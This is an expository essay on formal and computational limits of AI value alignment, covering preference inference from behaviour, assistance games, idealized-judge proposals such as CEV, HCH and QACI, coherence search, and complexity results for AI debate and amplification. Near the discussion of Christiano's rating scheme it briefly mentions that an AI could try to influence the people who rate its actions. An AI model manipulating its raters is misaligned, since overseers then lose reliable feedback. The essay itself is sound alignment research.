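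Lopez-Wild's construction similarly requires a worse and a better option to serve as 0 and 1. If a person were indifferent between all options, a search for such a pair would never end. This doesn't matter in practice, because almost anyone prefers a week in Rome to a week in hospital.

Undetected ties rarely matter in practice either. If an AI knows every utility to within 0.01 and picks the option with the highest estimate, its choice is at most 0.02 worse than the best. More accurate measurements reduce the possible loss, but they don't help with options on a par, because Chang's diner already knows everything relevant about the desserts.

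### Opposite values that produce the same behaviour

The theorem takes the person's preferences as given, but an observer sees only behaviour. People forget things, plan badly and give in to temptation, so an AI has to work out both what they want and how they go wrong in pursuing it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that an observer can't separate the two from behaviour alone.

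Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, which specifies what the person would do in every situation, so the planner contains all the person's skills and biases. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the person if together they produce the person's actual policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume, in the AI's favor, that it already knows this policy perfectly.

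A person's policy is compatible with every reward function, because we can pair any reward function with a planner that ignores it and always outputs that policy. The consequences can be severe, because whatever the AI does, there is some reward function for which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Maria, for example, wants to be healthy but smokes when she is stressed. At least three absurd explanations also fit everything she does.

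- Maria wants nothing. Her reward is always zero, and her planner produces her behaviour regardless.
- Maria never makes a mistake. She gets a reward of 1 for whatever she actually does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and her planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- Maria always does the worst thing possible. She gets −1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else, and her planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

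All three are about as simple as an explanation can be. A short program can recover Maria's policy from any compatible pair by applying the planner to the reward function, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each absurd pair adds only a few lines to the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is longer because it also has to separate Maria's mistakes from her goals. Whether it is longer depends on the programming language, and the sensible pair could be the shortest in a sufficiently strange one.

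They also construct an exact opposite of the sensible explanation. If we reverse the sign of Maria's reward function and have her planner reverse it again before using it, her behaviour stays the same. In this version, Maria wants to be ill but acts against that goal except when she is stressed. This explanation is about as long as the sensible one, since "minimise" is no harder to write than "maximise". Watching Maria will never change the relative odds an AI initially gives the two explanations, because both predict the same actions.

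This result depends little on computability. Finding the shortest program for something is uncomputable in general, but even an AI with one oracle that found shortest programs and another that predicted Maria's behaviour could not determine whether she wants to be healthy.

The AI needs assumptions about people that no observation can supply, which Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions". People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions. Existing methods build them in. Assuming Boltzmann rationality, for example, rules out the possibility that Maria always chooses the worst action. Other methods infer a person's preferences while also looking for particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a list of known biases may leave out important ones, which would lead the AI to infer the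 wrong preferences.

### Acting before the values are known

An AI also has to act while it is still learning. In an *assistance game*, a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward at the start, and the robot learns about it from what the person does. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, notes that this game reduces to a planning problem for a single agent that can't see the whole state of the world. This is easier than the NEXP-complete problem of planning for a team whose members each see different things.

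Even the single-agent problem can be undecidable. In 1999 Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon studied planning over an endless future with incomplete observations. They proved that no program can determine, for every such problem, whether some plan's expected total reward exceeds a given threshold. This is true even if the agent discounts later rewards.

With discounting, however, a program can approximate the best achievable reward as closely as we like. As with the discounted objectives described earlier, it can ignore everything after a certain step and compare plans only up to that point. A close enough approximation eventually shows whether the best reward is above or below the threshold, unless the two are exactly equal. The same exception applies when someone compares two prizes.

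Madani and colleagues showed that, without discounting, no program can reliably even approximate an agent's best chance of ever reaching a goal.

The reduction shows that assistance games are no harder than single-agent planning, but they could be easier, so it doesn't prove that they are undecidable. In the standard version, the person and the robot both see the whole world, and the only thing hidden from the robot is the person's reward function, which never changes. The undecidability proof relies on a hidden state that changes from step to step. The proof does apply if the robot sees only part of the world, because a game in which the person does nothing is then an ordinary planning problem.

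Since assistance games normally use discounting, the serious obstacle is computation time. If 1,000 steps matter, with two possible actions and two possible observations at each, the robot faces 4^1000, or about 10^602, possible histories. Planning for a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, so nobody expects a fast method that works in every case.

### How much a person would have to communicate

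An AI could ask people what they want. Nayebi calculates how much communication this takes in a model with N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives. Each objective assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every possible state of a task. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages until their expectations for each objective differ by at most ε, except with some small probability δ.

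For certain objectives, the agents must exchange at least a fixed multiple of M × N² × log(1/ε) bits. Nayebi's example gives each agent a private whole number from a range of size 2^n, and the objective is the sum of these numbers divided by 2^(n+1). If one agent sends another only t bits about its number, the chance that their expectations end up within ε is at most 2ε × 2^t. To agree with probability 1 − δ, they therefore need

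t ≥ log₂((1 − δ) / 2ε).

Unlimited computing power makes no difference, because the second agent can't calculate a number that the first one chose at random.

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 5.6 bits. One person and one AI with a million separate objectives would have to exchange 5.6 million bits, or about 0.7 megabytes. At ten bits per second, that would take the person six and a half days without a break, which is demanding but possible.

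The factor of N² is doubtful for this example. One agent could collect everyone's number and send back the total, so the amount of communication would grow roughly in proportion to N. This makes little difference with one person and one AI.

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) concludes that encoding "all human values" is "inherently intractable" and recommends agreeing on a short list of objectives. The general bound supports the claim of intractability only if the number of objectives is astronomically large, for example if every possible state of the world needs its own objective.

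A stronger bound applies to agents that first work out a complete set of shared beliefs and change their minds only gradually. It replaces log(1/ε) with D × ν + log(1/ε), where D is the number of possible states and ν measures how far apart the agents' beliefs start. A task with 100 independent yes-or-no features has 2^100, or about 10^30, states. Even if ν is one in a million, D × ν is about 10^24.

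If the agents start with the same beliefs, ν is zero and the size of the task no longer matters. Aaronson showed in 2005 that two such agents can agree after a number of messages that depends only on ε and δ. Nayebi considers shared starting beliefs unrealistic even for two people. But the agents may not need to agree about everything. If they know in advance that an objective depends on only 10 of the 100 features, they have 1,024 cases to settle instead of about 10^30.

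## Can the verdict of an idealized human judge be computed?

A person's choices alone don't reveal what they value, and asking the person takes time and yields mistaken answers. Many moral philosophers therefore define the good as what a judge better placed than any real person would approve of under ideal conditions. Several proposals for AI make such a judge's verdict the AI's goal. Since the judge doesn't exist, someone has to work out the verdict, or at least state precisely what it is.

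### Four judges from philosophy

Roderick Firth, Peter Railton, David Lewis and Michael Smith gave some of the best-known versions.

| Account | What it idealizes | What someone would have to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Firth, 1952 | An observer who knows every non-moral fact, imagines every situation vividly, and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent | The reactions of a mind very unlike a person's |
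| Railton, 1986 | The person, with full and vivid knowledge of themselves and their circumstances and no errors of reasoning | What this improved self would want the actual self to want |
| Lewis, 1989 | The person's imagination, which presents each option as fully as possible | What the person would then desire to desire |
| Smith, 1994 | The person's beliefs and desires, corrected, completed and made as coherent as possible | The most coherent set of desires, and whether everyone's would agree |

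Most defenders of such views hold that the judge's response makes something good, rather than merely detecting that it is. A passage quoted in *against utilitarianism*, a forum post about this literature, draws this distinction. It matters for computation because, on these views, we can't test an ideal judge against anything further, the way we can test a weather forecaster against the weather.

### Judges defined for an AI

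Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. His "volition" is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew. Yudkowsky proposes that a powerful AI should extrapolate everyone's volition by working out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. The AI would then act where those wishes agree. It would need to model each person's mind and predict how that mind would change through learning, argument and contact with others. The procedure is only a starting point, since extrapolated humanity could choose to replace it.

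Nick Bostrom uses the term *indirect normativity* for defining a goal by a procedure for finding it. The essay *Indirect decision theory* expresses this as a formula in which the utility of a world is how good "I" would judge it to be after an idealized process of reflection. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, gave a precise version that mostly idealizes the person's circumstances. A simulated person has a safe place to think, enormous computing power and as much time as they want, and then states a utility function. The definition amounts to a program that would print the utilities if run for long enough. Christiano did not consider this an adequate solution to controlling AI, but thought it was the first precise goal that wasn't obviously terrible.

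The forum post *extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that Christiano's approach leaves all the real work to the simulated people. It proposes instead discovering the human decision procedure through neuroscience, improving it by its own standards, and giving the AI the result. This would require a theory of how to improve a decision procedure, which nobody has. Christiano's approach doesn't need that theory, but its outcome depends on how well the simulated people manage.

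In 2016 Christiano described another judge, HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person, Hugh, has a machine that answers questions exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. HCH idealizes how much help a person can get, but each copy is still an ordinary human who may think for only a day. If each copy can ask ten questions and the tree has ten levels, it contains about 1.1 billion copies, who do about three million years of work in total. Computing the answer requires accurately predicting what each copy would do in its day.

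In QACI, short for "question-answer counterfactual interval", a real person receives a question on a computer and later saves an answer. The AI's goal depends on what that person would have saved if the question had been different. Leake and Persson write the whole definition in mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*. The definition idealizes very little about the person, but evaluating it would require computing an alternative history of the world.

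Each of these proposals yields one computable verdict only if reflection ends, the judge's information fits into one mind that a program can imitate, the definition picks out the right person, and different ways of reflecting agree. Any of these assumptions can fail even if the others hold.

### Reflection that never announces its end

Suppose a judge has to decide whether people may live in a valley next to a sealed machine. The machine runs a program on some input x, and if the program ever stops, the machine floods the valley. The judge has unlimited time and paper and makes no slips. Each day she works through one more step of the program. She answers "yes" as long as it is still running and changes to "no" if it stops. Her verdict on day n is therefore

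V(x, n) = "no" if the program has stopped on x within n steps, and "yes" otherwise.

Her final verdict, V(x), is the answer she eventually gives and never changes. It is "yes" exactly when the machine runs forever, so V is limit-computable. But if the program inside the machine is universal, no program can compute V(x) for every x, because that would decide the halting problem.

There is also no program that can calculate, for each x, a day after which the judge's verdict never changes. If there were, we could imitate her until that day and read off her final verdict, which would again decide halting. So no computable function of x bounds how long she takes to reach her final verdict.

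The judge could prove in many cases that a particular machine is safe. But if she relies on a fixed, reliable checker, the checker will never establish that the program C from Penrose's argument runs forever, although it does. She will correctly approve of a machine that runs C, but she will never find out that her reflection is over.

For one particular machine, some trivial program prints the right verdict, but nobody may be able to tell which one.

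Moral reflection can have the same form. Someone accepts a principle and then looks for a consequence monstrous enough that they would give it up. If the principle has infinitely many consequences, not having found such a consequence so far doesn't show that none exists.

Some verdicts never settle. For example, a judge might run a program on the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, starting each run only after the previous one halts, and change her mind each time a run halts. She changes her mind forever if and only if the program halts on every input, and whether it does is not even limit-computable. So we may be unable to determine, even in the limit, whether a judge has a final verdict.

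All of this assumes that the judge has unlimited paper. If she has a fixed amount of memory, receives no new information and follows fixed rules, she must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat herself, and a program with enough memory could determine whether her verdict is constant from then on. There are too many possible states for anyone to do this in practice, but an idealization that gives the judge more time without more memory still does not make her verdict uncomputable.

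Whether we can tell if HCH will return an answer also depends on limits. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, his copies do the same and no one ever answers. If he only asks about problems smaller than his own, the process ends. When questions and answers can be any length, each copy could carry out one step of a program and ask the next copy to continue, so no algorithm can determine in general whether an answer will ever come back. If questions are limited to 1,000 characters, there are only finitely many of them, and if Hugh's behaviour is also fixed and computable, a program can in principle find the ones that lead in a circle. The theory of AI debate covers which complexity classes versions of HCH can reach.

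### Knowing everything

Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact. If those facts include mathematics, the observer knows which programs halt and can immediately give the final verdict on every flood machine, so no program can imitate the observer. The observer also knows the answers to the second halting problem, the third and all the others. A person who revised their opinions forever could match the observer on the first halting problem but not on the rest.

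Most accounts require only that the judge have the *relevant* information, which makes the problem smaller. Whether a distant program halts has no bearing on whether someone should keep a promise to a friend. If a choice depends on only finitely many mathematical facts, a program could have them built in, although the programmer would have to know them. The flood machine is an exception because it is designed to make the uncomputable fact relevant.

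A different difficulty arises when the correct verdict depends on the verdict the judge gives. Suppose a proposal pays for a hospital if the judge rejects it, and not otherwise, and she considers the proposal good exactly if the hospital is funded. If she says "yes", the hospital isn't funded and she should have said "no". If she says "no", the hospital is funded and she should have said "yes". No amount of knowledge or computing power gives her a correct verdict. We could exclude such proposals, but a judge whose verdicts steer a powerful AI would often face questions whose answers depend on what she says. Yudkowsky was working on a related problem in 2004. The AI he proposed predicts what people will come to value, but its own actions shape that future, and he had not yet worked out how to avoid an infinite recursion.

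The philosopher David Sobel argued in 1994 that full information may be incoherent even when it concerns only ordinary lives. To compare two lives fairly, he thought, a judge must know from the inside what each is like. Not knowing the alternatives may be part of what it is like to grow up in a closed religious community. A judge who already knows them can't experience that life as its members do. She could live one life after another, forgetting each before starting the next, but she would then have to recall them all at once, which could distort her judgement.

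Connie Rosati made a similar objection in 1995 and added another. In a review, Norlin (1995) describes Rosati's target as the view that a person's good is what they would want if they grasped, intellectually and imaginatively, how their life might go. Rosati argued that what someone can grasp depends on their character. The traits that let a person appreciate one life may prevent them from appreciating another, so there may be no single fully informed version of anyone. She also doubted that a fully informed version's advice would have any authority over the actual person, whose ideals may conflict with their present motives. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's ideals are part of their motives, so an account that starts from those motives can include those ideals.

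Sobel's argument seems to require that every pair of lives have a definite ranking, but a defender of the idealized judge can drop that requirement. The judge could rank the lives that are clearly better or worse and give no verdict on the rest, just as a good definition of "bald" can leave some cases undecided. A program could also avoid the clash of memories by simulating each life separately, but someone would have to decide how to combine the reports, and more computing power would not settle that.

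### The cost of coherence

Smith requires the judge's desires to be as coherent as possible. Similarly, the philosopher John Rawls described moral reasoning as a search for *reflective equilibrium*, in which general principles and particular judgements fit together. In *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997) formulated the search for coherence as a precise problem and showed that it is computationally hard.

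They start with a finite set of beliefs and connect some pairs with weighted constraints. A positive constraint connects two beliefs that fit together, such as a principle and a judgement it justifies, and is satisfied if the person accepts both or rejects both. A negative constraint connects two beliefs that conflict, and is satisfied if the person accepts exactly one of them. The most coherent way to divide the beliefs into accepted and rejected is the one that satisfies constraints with the greatest total weight.

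With 100 beliefs there are 2^100 divisions, or about 1.27 × 10^30. A computer that checked a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years. A cleverer method is unlikely to be fast in every case, because the problem includes MAX CUT, in which we split the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. If we treat each node as a belief and each link as a negative constraint of weight 1, the most coherent division is the best split. MAX CUT is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP, so finding the most coherent division is NP-hard too.

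A judge with unlimited time could check every division, so this doesn't make an ideal judge uncomputable. It does matter for an AI or a person who has to approximate the judge. Thagard and Verbeurgt give a polynomial-time method whose average result over its random choices is guaranteed to be at least 87.8% of the greatest possible weight. A simple neural network did equally well on their test problems but has no such guarantee.

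But a division of beliefs can come close to the maximum weight and still get many of the beliefs wrong. Suppose someone has two groups of 50 beliefs. The constraints within the groups are all positive and have a total weight of 99, and one positive constraint of weight 1 connects the groups. If the person is sure of the first group, the best division accepts everything. Rejecting the whole second group still achieves 99% of the maximum but gets half of the beliefs wrong. The cognitive scientists Van Rooij and Wright also criticize the approach in *The Incoherence of Heuristically Explaining Coherence*, which finds conceptual confusions in Thagard and Verbeurgt's attempt to explain how people achieve coherence.

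Constraints alone can't even distinguish a set of beliefs from its opposite. If we swap the accepted and rejected beliefs, every constraint that was satisfied still is, and the total weight stays the same. Similarly, the reversed reward function explained Maria's smoking equally well. Thagard and Verbeurgt avoid the tie by favouring some beliefs from the start, which in science are the results of observation and experiment. They admit that it is much less obvious which beliefs to favour in ethics.

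The model also takes the constraints as given. In practice someone has to find out which beliefs conflict, and no program can decide whether two statements are consistent for every pair of statements in ordinary mathematical logic. For beliefs in everyday language, Huntsman and Thomas (2025) generated sets of propositions with known constraints and asked language models to reconstruct the constraints. Models optimised for reasoning gave promising results from a single prompt. That test had correct answers by construction, but there may be no correct answer about the constraints among a person's moral beliefs.

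### Pointing to the right person

A human life has a program that reproduces it, but a formal definition of the judge must specify which program. One option is to record someone's brain in detail and define the person as the shortest program that fits the recordings. Finding the shortest program is uncomputable in general, but a definition can still refer to it. That program could be the wrong one, for example if it describes the recording equipment well and the person badly. Brain emulation would supply a program more directly, if it worked.

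*Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* sets the problem aside by assuming unlimited computation and a complete causal model of the world and the brains in it. The AI then looks for the decision algorithm that matches a brain's causal structure and best compresses its behaviour.

QACI tries to define the person's location without such a model, in roughly these steps.

1. Consider every universe that a universal quantum Turing machine can generate.
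2. In each one, look for the actual question file, together with other data that should be unique to our world. To do this, consider pairs of programs. One program splits a state of the world into the file and everything else, and the other puts them back together. Simple and fast pairs get more weight.
3. Use the second program to replace the question with another of the same length, such as a request for a good way to score the AI's actions.
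4. Let the altered world run on, and find the answer that the person saves.
5. Read the answer as a formula that gives each possible action a score, and average the scores over all the candidate locations.

The definition doesn't have to describe the person's brain or body. The answer may also refer to the same person's answers to other questions, so the person can pass work from one interval to another. But the method works only if our world is computable, or close enough to a computable world for the search to succeed. The search must also find the real file and not a copy in a simulation that someone set up to capture the AI's goal. Leake and Persson include several defences against this, such as preferring the matching states closest in time.

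Parts of the definition are computable. Leake and Persson suggest a measure of simplicity in which a program's contribution shrinks with its length and with the number of steps it has run, so a finite calculation can approximate the unscaled total to any precision. But the pairs in step 2 must consist of programs that halt on every input, and no program can list exactly those. If one could, we could write a program that, given n, runs the nth program on the list with input n and adds one to the result. This program would always halt but differ from every program on the list. A time limit would remove this problem and would probably change little, because the definition already gives slow programs less weight.

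### Routes that lead to different judges

Even with a computable person and a fixed amount of time, the verdict may depend on how the reflection goes. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) considers a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would convert them too might regard the novel as brainwashing, or as offering a view of life that they are missing. After reading it, they would think the latter.

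We can add a second novel that makes people altruists, and suppose that whichever book someone reads first makes them immune to the other. In either order, the reader ends up knowing both books and being satisfied with their own values. Each outcome is easy to compute, but the instruction "do what this person would want if they had read everything" doesn't specify which one to use.

Thagard and Verbeurgt found a similar effect in their model. One of their methods takes beliefs one at a time and accepts or rejects each based on how well it fits those already settled. It can accept the worse of two competing hypotheses if that one comes first. They suggest that people with limited attention and memory may reason somewhat like this.

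Carlsmith asks what could make one route the correct one. The facts about the world don't seem to, because they don't determine how much weight to give empathy, simplicity or intuition. The person's actual views about how to reflect may conflict or be mistaken. If we appeal to the views they would hold after idealization, we have to say which idealization, and the definition keeps referring to itself without reaching a starting point, as happens when Hugh passes every question on. We could instead require that a procedure lead to a judge who endorses it, but this is too easy to satisfy, since a brainwashed person may also approve of the brainwashing. HCH has the same weakness when questions lead in a circle. If Hugh answers a question only by repeating the machine's answer to it, every possible answer fits the definition.

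Smith expected fully rational people to converge on the same desires. Carlsmith grants that different routes may converge, or agree on enough to be useful. Few plausible versions of a person would want to torture cats, for example, even if they disagreed about much else. But Carlsmith denies that a distant ideal self has automatic authority. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy that prefers intricate patterns of light to a world of happy puppies and can't explain why in terms he now understands. Carlsmith argues that deciding whether to trust that self is a choice about whom to become, not a discovery about what was valuable all along.

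Yudkowsky allowed for disagreement of this kind. He used the word *spread* for uncertainty about what someone would want, *muddle* for wishes that contradict themselves, and *distance* for how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the actual person. As spread and distance grow, instructions to do something lose force much faster than warnings not to do it. If a distant future self has an 80% chance of valuing cheesecake enormously for incomprehensible reasons, that is a poor reason to fill the world with cheesecake but a fairly good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have. If the extrapolation is too chaotic, the AI is supposed to call a programmer or shut down safely. He also accepted that different starting definitions might lead to different stable results. This approach tolerates disagreement that the AI can detect, but an AI that extrapolated along only one route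 might not notice that another route leads to a different result.

### Acting on a verdict nobody can work out

An AI doesn't have to compute a verdict to act on it. In a June 2004 mailing-list post, Yudkowsky described his proposed AI as a process that defines itself as an approximation to humanity's collective volition. Leake and Persson likewise require their AI only to choose an action with a high *expected* score.

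People often know things about quantities they can't fully calculate. The number 7^(10^100) has too many digits to write down, but its last digit is 1, because 7^4 ends in 1 and 10^100 is a multiple of 4. Similarly, we can be confident that no sensible extrapolation of Fred would want the solar system turned into paperclips, even though we can't carry out the extrapolation. Where no proof is available, the AI can use probabilities for mathematical statements, such as those from logical induction.

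Suppose an AI has to act on the final verdict about one of the flood machines. If people settle in the valley and the machine never stops, that is worth 1 unit. A flood costs 100, and keeping the valley empty is worth 0. An AI that is 95% sure that the machine never stops expects

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.05

from letting people settle, so it keeps the valley empty. It would need to be just over 99% sure to decide otherwise. If it can dismantle the machine at a cost of half a unit, it can do that and let people settle, which gains 0.5 whatever the final verdict would have been.

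The uncomputability of the verdict does not by itself prevent good decisions. The quality of the AI's guesses about the verdict matters more, and people can only partly test those guesses. If an AI predicts what a committee will conclude after a week, the committee can meet and check. Nobody can check a prediction about a million years of reflection, so an AI could be accurate about short deliberations and badly wrong about long ones without anyone being able to observe the error. Christiano later raised the concern that an AI might be capable enough to gain power but unable to reason well about such an abstract definition. He came to prefer a version in which real people get the time and security to deliberate and then rate what the AI did on a scale from −1 to 1. The AI can try to predict that rating as it would any other event in the world, but it can also try to influence the people who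 give it.

### What a deadline loses

If the person is computable, any of these proposals can be made computable by stopping the reflection after a fixed time and taking whatever the judge says then. In the valley, the judge would then approve of every machine still running at the deadline, including those that stop a moment later.

A long deadline doesn't help much. If the judge has a million years and a computer that performs a billion steps per second, she can follow a program for about 3.2 × 10^22 steps. A one-line program that counts to 10^23 and then stops would still be running at her deadline. Anyone who knows the deadline can write a program that runs past it. Nobody is likely to write such a program for ordinary moral questions, but a deadline still makes the verdict depend on an arbitrary number. Carlsmith observes that if the standard is what ten copies of you would want after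 a thousand years of thought, it is hard to say why it shouldn't be a hundred copies and a billion years.

The loss is much smaller if the judge may say how sure she is. At the deadline she could report that she has found no sign that the machine will stop but has not ruled it out, so people should dismantle it before they move in. That advice is good whether or not she would later have changed her mind. A deadline is most harmful when the definition requires a yes-or-no answer and the AI then does something irreversible.

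More time for reflection is also not always better. Carlsmith would at first defer to an imaginary civilisation of his copies that reflects on his behalf, but would trust it less as it became harder to understand. If long reflection can corrupt a judge as well as correct her, stopping early avoids some corruption but loses some corrections. Which effect is larger depends on the person and the path her reflection takes, and proving that the verdict is computable would not tell us which.

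## Do proofs about AI debate need the human judge to be a program?

In AI debate, two AI systems argue in front of a judge, who is an ordinary person with little time, unlike an idealized judge who can think for as long as a question requires. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train AI on tasks too complicated for people to judge unaided.

The two debaters, usually called Alice and Bob, each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each debater only for winning. The approach depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say that whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question.

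A debate can be short because it follows a single line of argument. Suppose the judge is choosing where to go on holiday, and Alice suggests Alaska while Bob suggests Bali. Alice says the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Neither lists everything about beaches and weather. If both debaters argue as well as possible, the line they follow is evidence about all the lines they left out.

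### Moves as quantifiers

To prove something about debate, Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a polynomial-time program that reads the question and the statements and names the winner. Alice's moves then correspond to the words "there is" in a logical formula, and Bob's to "for every". Consider this claim, in which x, y and z are each 0 or 1:

there is an x such that for every y there is a z such that (x = 1 or y = 1) and y ≠ z.

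Alice defends the claim and chooses x and z, while Bob attacks it and chooses y. Alice starts with x = 1, Bob picks either value for y, and Alice picks the opposite value for z. The judge puts the three numbers into the formula and sees that it holds. Alice can always win, so the claim is true. If Alice had to choose z before Bob chose y, Bob could win by making y equal to z, so the corresponding claim, "there are an x and a z such that for every y…", is false.

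With 100 variables there are 2^100 combinations of values, but the judge still sees only one of them.

With no statements, the judge works alone and can solve the problems in P. If Alice makes one statement, it can be a proof for the judge to check, which extends this to NP. Each further statement adds a quantifier. Irving and colleagues prove that when the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer.

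The proof uses the textbook result that every PSPACE problem can be written as such a formula. We can see why by imagining a program that uses little memory but may run for 2^100 steps. Alice claims that it eventually answers "yes".

1. Alice states what the program's memory contains halfway through the run.
2. Bob picks the half of the run that he says Alice has described wrongly.
3. They repeat this with the chosen half. After 100 rounds only one step is left, and the judge checks it.

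If Alice's claim is true, she can describe the memory correctly every time, and Bob never finds a false half. If the claim is false, at least one half is false whatever Alice says, and Bob can keep choosing a false one until the judge sees a step the program would not take. The memory has to be small because Alice writes out all of it each round.

Debate before a polynomial-time judge can't solve problems outside PSPACE, because a program with polynomial memory can try all possible debates one at a time and work out who wins with optimal play.

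Irving and colleagues also give the example of counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to divide the seven between the numbers below 8 and those from 8 to 15, and says four and three. Bob challenges the three. Alice then says there is one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges the two. Two rounds later, Alice is claiming that 15 is prime, and the judge sees that it is 3 × 5. For primes below 2^100, the debate takes 100 rounds, and the judge still tests only one number.

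The theorem uses a different judge for each problem. The judge only applies the rules for checking that problem, so a person could be the judge by following the same rules.

### How far other proposals reach

Hubinger (2020) applied the same test to other ways of training AI with human feedback in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*. He assumes that the human is a polynomial-time program that can consult the AI model, and that training can produce a model of any power. A proposal "accesses" a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, the human has a strategy that makes any optimally trained model answer correctly. The results are lower bounds, so a proposal may also access classes that aren't listed.

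Hubinger first listed several proposals in PSPACE but soon moved them up to EXP. In the corrected list, "weak" HCH is a tree of people who consult copies of themselves by exchanging ordinary text. In "strong" HCH, the text may also contain pointers to other texts of any length.

| Class | Proposal | How the human and the models work together |
|---|---|---|
| P | Imitation learning | The model copies the human |
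| PSPACE | Debate | The human judges between two models |
| EXP | Amplification with weak HCH | The model copies a human who can consult the model |
| EXP | Approval-based amplification | The human consults the model and scores its answers |
| EXP | Recursive reward modelling | The human consults earlier models to evaluate behaviour, and the evaluations train a reward for the next model |
| EXP | Market making | One model predicts the human's conclusion and another looks for arguments that would change it |
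| NEXP | Debate with cross-examination | A debater can question separate copies of its opponent |
| R | Amplification with strong HCH, or market making with pointers | As above, but messages can point to texts of any length |

In the proofs for amplification, the human advances a Turing machine by a single step. Suppose a machine reads a row of 0s and 1s from left to right to check whether the number of 1s is even. It starts in the state "even", switches between "even" and "odd" whenever it reads a 1, and stops at the end of the row. On the input 101, the work goes as follows.

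1. The human receives the question "What is the result from state 'even', reading the first symbol of 101?" The symbol is 1, so the human asks the model for the result from state "odd", reading the second symbol.
2. An optimal model answers as a human with the same help would. The second symbol is 0, so that human would ask about state "odd" and the third symbol.
3. The third symbol is 1, so the next question concerns state "even" at the end of the row.
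4. The machine stops there, so the answer is "even", and every earlier question has the same answer.

This works for any machine that halts. The answer is right when no steps are left, and if it is right with k steps left, it is also right with k + 1. But each question contains the whole tape, so the tape has to be short enough for the human to read, which limits this version of the proof to PSPACE.

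To reach EXP, the human asks about one square at a time, for example "What is on square 5,000 after 10^30 steps?" The answer depends on a few facts about the previous step, which the human asks the model for. The number 10^30 has only 31 digits, so the questions stay short even when the run and the tape are exponentially long. Strong HCH isn't limited to exponentially long runs, because the human can pass on a pointer to the tape and never has to read all of it.

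The pointer versions reach R, the class of decidable problems, and the proof depends on the machine halting. If a machine runs forever, training only requires the answer at each step to match the answer at the next, so a model that always outputs "yes" or always outputs "no" meets the requirement.

### The objection that nobody can build an optimal model

In the comments under Hubinger's essay, one reader argued that these results undermine the proposals. Nobody can build machines that solve problems outside P, the reader said, but an optimal model would solve such problems, so no real model will be optimal. Existing arguments that the proposals are safe describe only optimal models and therefore tell us nothing about the models that people will actually train. (The argument assumes that P differs from PSPACE.)

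Others replied that P is a poor description of what people and machines can do. A complexity class describes how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with its size, and a laptop can solve small cases of problems well outside P. One commenter said they could solve any logic puzzle of a certain type with fewer than ten clauses, even though such puzzles are NP-complete in general, but could not multiply a trillion numbers, which is a problem in P. On this view, the classes are analogies that show how a proposal could turn limited human ability into something greater. Irving and colleagues had called their comparison "analogies only" and did not expect practical training methods to reach all of PSPACE.

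Hubinger accepted this reading. He also agreed that arguments about optimal models don't automatically apply to real ones, and said that this calls for guarantees that hold away from the optimum. So the reply defends the classification but concedes the objector's main point about safety. The debate theorem is also a more convincing analogy than the others. Its proof narrows a disagreement to a point that the judge can check, which is how debate should work with people, whereas nobody expects people to simulate Turing machines.

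### Why a single prover needs the judge's formula

If the judge is a program, the second debater looks unnecessary. In an *interactive proof*, one powerful prover tries to convince a verifier, who has limited time but can flip coins and ask follow-up questions. IP is the class of problems for which such a verifier can accept true claims with probability above 2/3 and false ones with probability below 1/3. Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE, so one prover can settle everything that two debaters can, and we don't have to assume that an equally able opponent will expose the prover's lies.

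The proof turns logic into arithmetic. "Not x" becomes 1 − x, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), which equals x + y − xy. These formulas give the usual logical results when x and y are 0 (false) or 1 (true), but we can also put in other numbers. Suppose the prover claims that "x or y" is true for three of the four combinations of 0 and 1. The verifier does all the arithmetic modulo 101, keeping only remainders after division by 101.

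1. The prover adds up the formula over y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result, 1 + x. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 1 and 2, add up to 3.
2. The verifier picks a random value, say x = 57, where the expression equals 58.
3. The prover sends the original formula with x = 57, which is 57 − 56y. The verifier checks that its values at y = 0 and y = 1, which are 57 and 1, add up to 58.
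4. The verifier picks another random value, say y = 20, where this expression equals 48.
5. The verifier evaluates the original formula at x = 57 and y = 20, gets 48 and accepts.

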